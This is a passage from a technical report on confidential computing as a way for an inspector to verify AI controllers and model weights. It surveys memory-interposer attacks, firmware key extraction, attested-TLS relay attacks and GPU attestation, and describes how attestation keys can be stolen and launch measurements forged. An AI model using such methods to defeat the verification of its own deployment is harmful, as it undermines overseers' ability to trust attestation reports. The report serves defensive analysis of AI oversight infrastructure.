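XTS also does not provide freshness, the property that lets a processor detect when old data has replaced new data. If somebody puts 1111 back at address 1 after the second write, the processor decrypts it to "approve" and has no sign that the current value should be "refuse".

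### The hash tree that early SGX used

The first version of SGX, for PCs, did provide freshness. It used a tree similar to the hash tree that can check a large weights file, but the processor had to update this tree every time it wrote to protected memory.

For each 64-byte line of memory, the processor kept a counter that went up with every write. The counter went into the encryption, so writing the same data twice to the same address gave two different ciphertexts. The processor also stored a keyed hash of the line, which nobody could compute without a secret key in the chip:

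tagᵢ = MAC_k(addressᵢ, counterᵢ, Cᵢ)

If an attacker altered the line, the tag no longer matched. An attacker could instead restore an old line with its old counter and tag, which still matched each other. To prevent this, a second level of counters and tags protected the first, a third protected the second, and so on up to a few counters inside the processor. An attacker could rewrite everything in the memory modules but could not roll back the counters in the processor, so the replayed data failed the check.

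The tree takes up memory and slows access to it. In early chips it used roughly a quarter of the memory reserved for enclaves. If each node covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of memory needs eight levels and a terabyte needs twelve, and in the worst case the processor has to check every level before it can use a line of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues say in *Poster*, a summary of their TEE.fail attack, that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A model with 140 gigabytes of weights could not have fitted in the older kind of enclave. Sakurai adds that Intel has discontinued the PC version, partly because of its performance.

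Intel removed the defence against memory tampering around the time enclaves became large enough for serious AI work. The trade-off made sense for cloud companies, which keep their servers behind locked doors.

### Cheap attacks on memory modules

Many engineers used to think that only well-funded laboratories could attack the connection between processor and memory. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. Academic teams have since done it for $1,000 or less. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester) puts the cost of its 2024 attack at about $10. KU Leuven gives less than 50 euros for its successor, Battering RAM. Keysight reports $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap, another 2025 attack. TEE.fail, later that year, cost under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 of parts for the newest attack,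 not counting research or assembly.

All of the attacks except BadRAM use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer lets the attacker watch the memory traffic, and an active one also lets the attacker interfere with it. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module, and current servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Systems affected | Physical access | Main result |
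|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | One-time access to a memory module | An altered virtual machine passes attestation as genuine |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Active interposer | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Passive interposer | Theft of SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Passive interposer | Theft of Intel attestation keys, and of signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |
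| DDRop | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Active interposer, installed in minutes | On TDX, a false launch measurement in a valid report |

An attacker usually needs control of the machine's privileged software as well as physical access. DDRop assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, and TEE.fail required changes to the operating system's kernel. The machine's owner has this control from the start, but a thief who gets into the server room for five minutes may not.

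BadRAM exploits the small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the computer. The researchers changed the chip's data so that the module appeared larger than it was, which made two addresses lead to the same memory location. AMD's table protected only one of them, so the researchers used the other. This let them give an altered virtual machine the launch measurement of an approved one. The report containing the false measurement carried a genuine signature from AMD's secure processor, whose key had never left the chip.

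AMD responded with a start-up firmware check for duplicate addresses. According to Asad and colleagues, the attestation report now shows whether a machine has completed the check, so a verifier can reject machines that have not. Intel's server enclaves already had a similar check.

Battering RAM defeats checks of this kind because its interposer creates the duplicate addresses only after the machine has started. The researchers say it turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) confirms that the method gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. A start-up check can find a fault that is always present, but it is a weak defence against equipment the attacker can turn on later. The technique does not work on DDR5, whose redesigned command signals make duplicate addresses impractical.

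### How watching memory exposes an attestation key

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, use the repetition in XTS to steal a signing key. TEE.fail extends the method from DDR4 to DDR5 memory.

Intel's attestation reports use a signature scheme called ECDSA. The signer has a private key *d* and picks a new secret number *k* for each signature. From *k* it computes a public number *r*, and then

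s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula and compute the private key:

d = (s·k − h) · r⁻¹ mod n

To compute *r* quickly, the program precomputes a table of values, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry that corresponds to those bits. The table is in encrypted memory, but it has few entries and each has its own recognisable ciphertext. An observer who sees which entries the program fetches, and in what order, can work out *k*. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key from one signing operation.

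Both SGX and TDX depend on an Intel enclave that certifies the attestation keys on each machine. The team extracted this enclave's key from a server that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could certify attestation keys they had created themselves and sign SGX or TDX reports for software running outside any enclave. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

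The attack also undermined attestation for GPUs. To trust a model running on an Nvidia GPU, a verifier needs evidence about the GPU, about the processor that directs it, and that both are in the same machine. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A web interface for a language model then passed Nvidia's attestation while its workload ran without any protection. The GPU's own key remained secure, but the processor's report, which was supposed to guarantee that the GPU was attached, could be forged.

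AMD's reports are harder to forge this way, because AMD's secure processor signs them and its key does not pass through the memory modules. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature prevents the hypervisor from seeing a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone from reading the signals on the circuit board. On a current AMD server with this feature available, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a protected virtual machine. If an approved inference program signs its answers with such a key, the owner could steal the key and sign answers from another model.

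### DDRop and the attacks of 2026

Passive DDR5 interposers were bulky, and the attacker had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, which somebody might notice. The DDRop interposer is a compact board that runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported on 14 September that DDRop was the first active interposer to work on DDR5, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

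The device makes the memory module discard a write without the processor noticing. The old value stays in place and still decrypts correctly because it was encrypted for that address. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

In TDX, Intel's firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. The researchers suppressed the writes that should have cleared a new table, so contents they had prepared earlier remained in it. This let their own virtual machine reach any physical address.

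First, they attacked another party's virtual machine by corrupting the setting that forbids debugging. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Once debugging was on, they copied the victim's memory in readable form and then restored the original setting. The victim's attestation status showed nothing unusual. If that memory had held a developer's model weights, the attackers would have obtained a copy.

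The other use is more serious for an inspector. The researchers started a virtual machine with software of their choice and overwrote its launch measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report with the false measurement. An owner could do the same with an altered AI controller. The report would pass even if the inspector had recorded the machine's public key on the first day and sent a fresh nonce every hour, because it comes from the right chip and is newly signed.

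Some recent attacks use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change SEV-SNP memory or forge attestation reports, and *SKYFALL* describes another that extracts data from SEV-SNP virtual machines through the processor's cache. Chipmakers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, but the owner has to install it. The lack of freshness, however, is a property of the memory encryption itself, and Intel told the TEE.fail team that an update could not change the encryption circuits in existing processors.

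### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say that enclaves were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel says that AES-XTS offers limited confidentiality and no protection of integrity or freshness against an attacker with physical access, and that it published these limits in 2021. It therefore did not plan to enter WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

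Leaving physical access out of the threat model is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company mostly needs protection from hackers who take over the hypervisor and from other customers on the same machine. Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential AI, argue that the attacks confirm this choice was right.

In most clouds, the same company houses the machine and operates the hypervisor, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company only in its second role. This makes sense if the threat is a hacked hypervisor or a system administrator without physical access to the servers, but much less sense if the threat is the company itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that vendors present confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. They add that an attacker could get physical access through a rogue technician,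 through tampering with parts in transit, or through a government that compels the provider to grant it.

In their reply, the chipmakers effectively admit that their product is unsuitable when the owner of an AI controller is the adversary. Intel advises anyone who relies on its reports to understand how well the platform is physically protected. An inspector who follows this advice would have to conclude that a machine on the owner's premises has almost no physical protection from the owner.

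Some services have ignored the limit. Chuang and colleagues examined blockchain networks that let any computer join, wherever it is, if it presents a valid report. One of them, Secret, shared a master key among all the machines that validated its transactions. The researchers extracted that key from one enclave and could use it to decrypt the confidential data of the whole network, whose currency had a market value of $57 million. A developer who releases the key to a model's weights to any machine with a valid report would run much the same risk, because one dishonest customer with an interposer would be enough to lose the model.

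### Remedies

As a technical measure, Intel proposes a mode called cryptographic integrity, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The processor stores a short keyed tag with each line of memory and checks it on every read. This detects data that somebody has altered or encrypted under another key, which is why Intel recommended the mode against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode is worth enabling, and it blocks DDRop's attack on another party's virtual machine. But an old line that the attacker has kept still has a valid tag, so De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves, which is the situation when the owner is the adversary.

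Other proposals try to establish where the chip is, without modifying it. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, for example, a trusted organisation signs a certificate for the permanent identification number of each processor in its buildings. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation report, then confirms that the number in the report is on the organisation's certificate. A report from an uncertified machine elsewhere fails this check, even if the machine's owner has extracted its attestation key, because the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to that machine's number. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can withdraw the machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker.

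Several similar schemes exist. AMD can give a registered cloud company a special signing key for its servers, but apparently does not offer this to other organisations. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are open to any owner but cover only Intel's enclaves. A third scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance, links the enclave to a trusted platform module in the host machine, so a verifier also has to consider attacks on the module. The scheme's reports take around 300 to 550 milliseconds. If an inspector asks for a report once an hour, speed matters little compared with whether the scheme covers the chip in question and who signs the certificate.

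These certificates leave the encryption unrepaired and move the verifier's trust from the chip to the people who guard it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. If the controller were on the owner's premises, such a certificate would confirm only that the machine is where the owner can tamper with it. The approach could work if the owner and the inspector agreed to house the controller with a third party. That would suit a server that answers requests over a network, but would hardly be practical for a controller that has to travel inside a vehicle.

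Even without such a scheme, an inspector should record the processor's identification number along with its public key. Attestation keys change whenever the chipmaker updates the trusted firmware, as Sakurai notes, but the number stays the same. This record prevents the owner from substituting a key stolen from another machine, though it doesn't protect against the use of a key stolen from the inspected machine.

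A full repair requires new processors. De Meulemeester names two sound approaches. One is strong cryptography like that in early SGX, which Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is to put memory inside the processor's package, where an interposer cannot easily reach it, but this limits how much memory a machine can have and makes it harder to expand. Chuang and colleagues regard encryption that guarantees freshness and scales to server-sized memory as an open research problem.

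A partial repair may be easier, because the attestation keys, launch measurements and memory tables that these attacks exploit take up far less space than a model's weights. A future processor could keep them on the chip or protect them with a small hash tree, and leave the weights under ordinary XTS encryption. An owner with an interposer could then no longer steal the attestation key or replace the launch measurement in this way, but might still change what the controller does by replaying old data elsewhere in memory.

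Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD is also building physical protection into its silicon, covering the back of the chip. The work appears to concern Versal, a line of adaptable chips, rather than AMD's server processors. Shielding the back of a processor would also leave the separate memory modules exposed, so a controller on hostile premises would still need an enclosure around the whole board.

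## Stolen signing keys, old firmware and relayed reports

A report can have a valid signature, the approved measurements and a fresh nonce but still not describe the machine in question. Someone may have signed it with a stolen key or forwarded it from another machine. The right chip could also be running old firmware with a known flaw and reporting that it is up to date.

Chipmakers defend against old firmware mainly by making the signing key depend on the firmware version, which also limits the damage from many key thefts.

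### How a firmware version becomes part of a key

AMD's first protected virtual machines lacked this defence. Each chip had one fixed signing key, and the firmware version was only a number in the report. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how an attacker could reinstall an old version, use its flaws to extract the key, and then sign reports that claimed any version. New firmware didn't help because it could not change the key.

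SEV-SNP replaced the fixed key with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. Each chip has a secret 256-bit root seed in its fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that can change state only once. Each firmware release has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious flaw. At start-up, the chip's permanent boot code hashes the seed again and again:

S₂₅₅ = root seed, and Sᵥ₋₁ = H(Sᵥ)

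Firmware with version number *v* receives only values derived from Sᵥ. The boot code erases everything above Sᵥ and locks the root seed until the next power-up. Producing S₄ takes 251 rounds of hashing, and producing S₃ takes 252. Anyone with S₄ can compute S₃ by hashing once more, but computing S₄ from S₃ would require reversing the hash function. An intruder who takes over version 3 therefore can't derive the secrets of later versions.

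The full derivation repeats this for three components: the secure processor's boot loader, its SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each stage starts from the output of the one before, and the last value determines the key pair. An online AMD service supplies a certificate for each chip and combination of versions. If a machine on version 3 signs a report that claims version 4, the verifier fetches the version 4 certificate, which contains a different public key, and rejects the signature.

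AMD deliberately lets newer firmware sign as an older version so that operators can roll back. This is harmless if the verifier sets a minimum version, but the scheme does not help a verifier that accepts every valid signature. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel's certified key likewise depends on the processor's identity and firmware level.

### Earlier breaches that updates could repair

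Versioned keys let chipmakers recover from some severe failures. Foreshadow, an attack that researchers disclosed in August 2018, broke Intel's SGX without physical access. To save time, a processor often carries out instructions before it finishes checking whether the program is allowed to, and discards the results if it isn't. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, the small fast memory inside the processor. The researchers used those traces to read enclave data, including the attestation key of Intel's own report-signing enclave. Intel issued microcode that empties the innermost cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and updated machines received new attestation keys. Intel's attestation service also began to take account of hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core and therefore its cache.

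ÆPIC Leak, from 2022, was a simpler fault. Reading undefined parts of the address range of the processor's interrupt controller returned leftover data from the cache system, some of it from enclaves. An attacker with administrator rights could recover SGX attestation keys this way in seconds. Intel again released microcode and renewed the keys, and it also revised the software kit for writing enclaves.

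The third failure was in AMD's processors, whose microcode loader did not properly verify the signatures on updates. The loader used a keyed checksum where it needed a hash function, and Google's security team found that the key was an example printed in a US government standard. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore load their own microcode and change how the processor carried out instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix on 17 December, and both companies made it public on 3 February 2025. The fix required new microcode and, on some machines, new SEV firmware. AMD says that a protected virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the fix is in place.

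That confirmation depends on how securely the signing key is tied to the microcode version. If a machine running the old microcode can sign as though it had the new one, a verifier cannot tell a repaired machine from a vulnerable one.

### The EPYC Milan extraction

Shen and Qin broke that link on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, without using any equipment or opening the case. Their attacker controls the host's operating system and can rewrite the flash memory that holds the start-up firmware, for instance through a server's remote management controller. AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand an attacker with these powers, so AMD cannot exclude this attack from its threat model as it did the memory interposers.

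The first step, which Shen and Qin call MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the secure processor. Milan's boot code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but does not check the decrypted result. Every Milan chip also uses the same secret to protect the decryption step, so anyone who learns it can make validly signed firmware decrypt to something else. AMD disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. It stopped shipping encrypted firmware for these chips and raised the version number. The old firmware still starts on a Milan chip because its signature remains valid and the boot code does not block older versions. But an attacker who used it could obtain only the lowest version's key, so the versioned key had limited the damage as intended.

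The second step, BadFuse, defeats the containment. AMD assumed that the root seed was safe if later software could not read it. A lock blocks reading once the boot code has loaded the seed, and it held up when Shen and Qin tested it. But a separate circuit burns the fuses, and nothing prevented old firmware from using it on the secret area.

Shen and Qin found two ways to learn the seed by writing to the chip's fuses. In the first, they burned in the fingerprint of their own public key in place of AMD's. The chip then accepted firmware that they had signed themselves and labelled version 255, and gave it a value equivalent to the root seed. The second relies on fuses changing in only one direction. Setting a bit changes the signing key only if that bit was clear, so each attempt reveals one bit. This takes up to 256 restarts, or about 21 hours if each restart takes five minutes. AMD had designed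 error-correction and checksum tests that could have exposed such changes to the seed, but they were switched off.

The bit-by-bit method also ruins the chip's own copy of the seed, because every bit ends up set. The chip then derives a key that AMD never certified, while the attacker keeps a copy of the original seed. An inspector who visited and restarted the machine from clean firmware should notice this, but one who relied on reports over the network would not, because a program with the stolen seed can keep sending valid reports.

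AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) lists the processors that the first step affects: the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded version, and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX workstation chips. The workstation chips have no versioned key to steal, but an attacker could plant code in their start-up firmware before the machine reaches its buyer. Rewriting the flash memory with an official image removes such code. AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations compare the decrypted firmware with a signed hash, which prevents the first step. Shen and Qin demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unclear whether newer fuse circuits have the same gap.

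No update can fully repair Milan, because the faulty boot code is permanent. AMD says in its notice that MilanLaunchy is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. That is true only while a machine stays on such firmware, and an owner or an intruder with administrator rights can reinstall the old package. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse in April 2026, AMD answered that no action was needed, since the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is unconvincing, because AMD's 2021 repair relied on old firmware being unable to sign as new firmware, and BadFuse lets it do so.

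In 2021 another team had already used voltage glitching, a physical attack, to extract the same kind of seed from Zen 1 to Zen 3 processors, but they had to open the machine. Anyone who gains remote administrative control of a server can use the software attack. This attack also undermines the microcode repair, because a Milan machine could run the flawed microcode and present a report that shows the fix.

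New designs could avoid the problem fairly easily. Shen and Qin recommend write protection for the secret fuses, compulsory checksums, and no option to replace AMD's public key. They also consider mixing a hash of the firmware into the key, so that altered firmware would derive the wrong key whatever version it reported. But AMD could then no longer issue several releases under one version number, and operators could no longer roll back the firmware.

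### What a thief can do before revocation

After a leak, a chipmaker can raise the minimum version or revoke a single chip's certificate. Raising the minimum works if the thief has only an old version's key, as after Foreshadow. Raising it doesn't help against someone with a Milan root seed, who can compute the key for every version, including those AMD has not released. The verifier then has to reject that chip altogether.

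Someone first has to discover the theft. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and the copy signs exactly as the original would, so a careful thief may never be noticed. The early SGX scheme made detection harder because Intel, to protect privacy, used group signatures, which showed that a genuine Intel processor had signed a report but not which one. A thief with one stolen key could therefore pose as any processor in a large group. Current reports identify the chip, so a verifier can at least notice when one chip appears to be in two places.

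Suppose the owner of the inspected machine extracts its key at the start of the second month, and AMD revokes the certificate at the end of the fourth. If the inspector receives a report every hour, about 2,200 reports arrive between those dates, and the inspector cannot tell which were true. The owner could also have used the key on a thousand computers at once and put any measurement in any report. If the inspector shows a third party reports from before the extraction, the third party cannot be sure they are genuine, because the owner can sign new reports with old nonces. Lodging a dated copy of the earlier reports with someone independent before the extraction would prevent this doubt.

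A stolen key can keep working even after it is revoked. Many verifiers store certificates and revocation lists to avoid a network request for every check, and one that refreshes its list weekly can accept a revoked key for up to a week. Refreshing hourly cuts this to an hour, but then a failure of the chipmaker's service either stops every machine or leaves the verifier using an old list.

A verifier dealing with a hostile owner should probably refuse reports from all Milan chips. AMD certifies each generation under its own product-line key, so a seed from a Milan chip cannot produce a report that passes as one from a newer generation. Honest owners would have to replace working servers. The signing keys that AMD issues to cloud companies do not avoid the problem, because they reach each server through a channel that the server's VCEK protects.

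### Relayed reports

An attacker can also mislead a verifier by forwarding a report from an uncompromised chip in another machine. Most services check attestation while they set up a connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. In the opening handshake, the client picks a secret number *x* and sends gˣ, and the server picks *y* and sends gʸ. Both can then compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot. They use it to derive one set of keys for the rest of the handshake and another for application data.

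Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this connection. The chip signs a field that the enclave can fill with any data, and designers use that field to bind the report to the connection. In a relay attack, an attacker between the client and a genuine enclave obtains a report from the enclave and presents it to the client as its own. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned that a compromised endpoint could claim the properties of a third system. Its remedy, RA-TLS, put the binding in the server's certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden with Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura, later found that RA-TLS allows diversion attacks, in which a connection meant for one server reaches another, compromised server.

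Sardar then worked with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet to examine relay attacks on designs that deliver the report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The table follows the list in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the IETF.

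| Value that ties the report to the connection | Known use |
|---|---|
| Random number in the client's TLS greeting | Meta's original design |
| Separate random number for attestation | None listed |
| Early exporter, a value computed at the start of the handshake | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation number and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
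| Attestation number, early exporter and server's public key | An IETF draft, whose authors later withdrew it |

All seven methods failed once the attacker had the server's private key. A random number from the client shows that the report is fresh, but the attacker can forward the number to the enclave. The early exporter depends only on the client's greeting, which the attacker can also forward. The public key identifies whoever has the private key, which by assumption now includes the attacker. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) defines three levels of binding: to the shared secret gˣʸ, to the handshake keys, and to the keys for application data. None of the methods reached even the lowest level.

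The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system, Private Processing for WhatsApp, without finding the relay attack, but its review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

CVE-2026-33697 is a flaw in Cocos AI, software for running AI workloads in enclaves. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel hardware, and no patch existed when the entry appeared in March. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says that version 0.9.0 mitigates the flaw. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions the CVE alongside Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast, but the NVD entry covers only Cocos AI.

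OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) reports that Contrast accepted any valid report with the expected measurements, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept the network traffic and had compromised one machine anywhere could impersonate a Contrast service. The entry, from late September, implies that version 1.16.0 fixes this, though Sardar and colleagues' draft from earlier that month still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. A third supplier, Privasys, archived its handshake-based code in early September. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) recorded another critical error in a Privasys product, this time in how the software validates where a message came from.

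A good protocol does not help if the verifier doesn't check the binding field. In August, Cocos AI published an advisory that its AMD verification path could accept a report in which that field was empty.

### How serious the relay flaw is

The attacker first has to extract the server's private key from an enclave, which may be possible through physical access or leaks like Foreshadow, according to NVD. This is hard for a remote intruder but much easier for the machine's owner, since TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a current AMD server. With weak binding, a customer who chooses a service in a well-guarded data centre may still lose data to somebody who has one compromised machine at home and a position on the network between the customer and the service.

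Sardar and colleagues compare their score of 7.5 with 5.3 for BadRAM and no score for TEE.fail, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail has none because the chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and a relay may also begin with a physical attack. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* replies that one way of binding reports has failed, not attestation as a whole. This distinction is correct, though Anjuna has an interest in it because it sells a product that checks a machine before supplying it with secrets.

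Sardar recommends attesting after the handshake and binding the report to a value that both ends derive from the finished connection. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the enclave, and these produce different values, so the enclave's report does not match the client's connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which needs no change to existing TLS software. It puts a hash of gʸ into the report, and the client computes the same hash from what it received. An attacker who forwards that report but does not know *y* cannot read the traffic. Sardar and colleagues argue that a binding has to include a shared secret. Because gʸ is public, TLSLatch depends on the protected machine keeping *y* secret. Neither approach helps if the attacker can read the connection's keys from the enclave's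 memory.

Binding also covers only the connections on which someone checks it, so an owner can still use the approved controller for the inspector and a different one for everyone else. To rule this out, users have to check the reports on their own connections, or the inspector has to connect in a way the owner cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

### Proof of Cloud

An ordinary attestation report describes the chip and its software but not the chip's location, so a customer cannot use it to confirm that an AI service runs in a large company's cloud, as claimed. Rezabek and colleagues try to address this with Data Center Execution Assurance, the third location scheme that Sakurai compared with his own. It produces a "Proof of Cloud", which combines the chipmaker's evidence with a statement from the data center's operator.

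The statement comes from the trusted platform module in the host machine. By certifying the module's permanent key, the cloud company vouches that the module is in one of its servers. The module records the software the host started, including the hypervisor. The protected virtual machine gets a report from Intel's TDX and a signed report from a virtual module linked to the physical one. These two reports cover much of the same software, so the verifier can compare their entries one by one, from the virtual firmware to the operating system and its programs.

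Matching entries would not be enough, because two machines that start identical software record identical values. An attacker could pair an enclave report from a machine at home with a module report from a rented cloud server, which Rezabek and colleagues call a mix-and-match proxy attack. Their protocol links the two reports cryptographically from inside the virtual machine, and they prove in a mathematical model that the link holds even if the host's software is malicious. A thief who stole a key from an Intel processor at home would still need a matching report from a module that the cloud company had certified.

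The prototype runs on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP records the software present at launch but has no registers for software that starts later, so the scheme cannot yet support it. Arm's CCA has such registers, so the protocol should work on it unchanged.

In exchange, the verifier now has to trust the cloud company to certify only modules in its own buildings, guard its certificate keys, and keep people with interposers away from its servers. When a customer rents an ordinary virtual machine, the module is software that the company runs, so the verifier must also trust the company's hypervisor. Renting a whole physical server reduces this dependence, because the measurements then include the hypervisor. If the link to the module fails, the verifier has only an ordinary enclave report.

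Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future sales than it could gain by attacking one customer. That argument is persuasive for a bank or a hospital, but weaker if a government can compel the company to cooperate in secret, or if the company has a stake in the result, for example because it owns the model under inspection. Sakurai relies on similar trust when he presents his organisational certificates as a defence against relays too. He reasons that a diverted connection is dangerous only if it reaches a machine that somebody can attack physically.

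Guarding a building does not stop software attacks. Shen and Qin extracted the Milan seed without touching the processor, and an intruder with the same control over a server in a well-run data centre could do the same. A verifier who accepts a certificate of location still has to find out which processor generation the machine uses and who can rewrite its firmware.

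## Protecting models on neural co-processors and GPUs

A large model runs mostly on an accelerator outside the processor's enclave, usually a GPU in a server and often a neural processing unit (NPU) in a phone, car or robot. The enclave has to send the weights and the user's data to this chip, which needs them unencrypted to compute with them.

Running the model on a separate accelerator gives the owner of the inspected machine three more places to attack. The owner could tap the link between the main processor and the accelerator, normally a PCI Express (PCIe) connection in a server, and read or replace the weights as they cross it. The owner could also target the accelerator's memory, where the weights stay as long as the model runs, because an administrator can read and rewrite the memory of an ordinary GPU. Finally, the owner could load altered firmware that makes the accelerator use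 other weights. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100, cites experiments in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching memory and PCIe traffic.

### How Nvidia extends the enclave to the GPU

Academic designs came first, but their inventors could not change Nvidia's chips. Graviton (2018) needed a different command processor in the GPU, so its designers could test it only in emulation. HIX (2019) changed the connection between processor and GPU but left PCIe and the GPU's memory open to hardware attacks. Nvidia introduced the first commercial version with its Hopper generation (including the H100) and continued it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). For this protection, the GPU has to work with a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.

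Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the start-up sequence, and Gu and colleagues add detail from their own tests:

1. The machine's operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
2. The GPU checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region of GPU memory.
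4. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it. An H100 uses 44 of these keys.
5. The virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report and checks it.
6. If the report passes, the driver lets programs run on the GPU.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole register space of an H100, about 4.2 million fields. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia does not document what most registers do, so an outsider cannot tell whether those 1,042 are harmless. The researchers ask the company to explain them.

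The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts each message and attaches a tag that exposes any alteration. Both ends also include a message counter in the encryption so that the receiver can detect replayed messages, a protection that current server memory lacks.

The link is only partly protected. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its control commands but leaves most of the bookkeeping data readable. Someone who controls the host can follow the progress of commands and could change the pointers that mark which command comes next, so that the GPU repeats, skips or reorders some of them. The time a large transfer takes also reveals its size. These weaknesses affect control information rather than the weights, but skipped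 commands should still concern an inspector. The researchers recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data too. They could not assess the path that carries the model's computations because Nvidia's software for it is closed source.

### Combining the GPU's report with the processor's

Each GPU has a secret fused into it at the factory. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, so altered firmware produces a different key. The GPU's attestation report contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, uses Nvidia's online service to check whether any has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference files that Nvidia publishes for each driver and firmware version. A GPU in debugging mode fails the check.

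A valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU started approved firmware in confidential mode. It does not identify the model, because the weights arrive later from the virtual machine. To identify the model, the verifier also needs the processor's report on the virtual machine, and the software inside has to measure the weights before sending them to the GPU. The verifier also has to know that the two chips are working together. One way to ensure this is to include the GPU check in the measured software, which loads the model only if the check passes.

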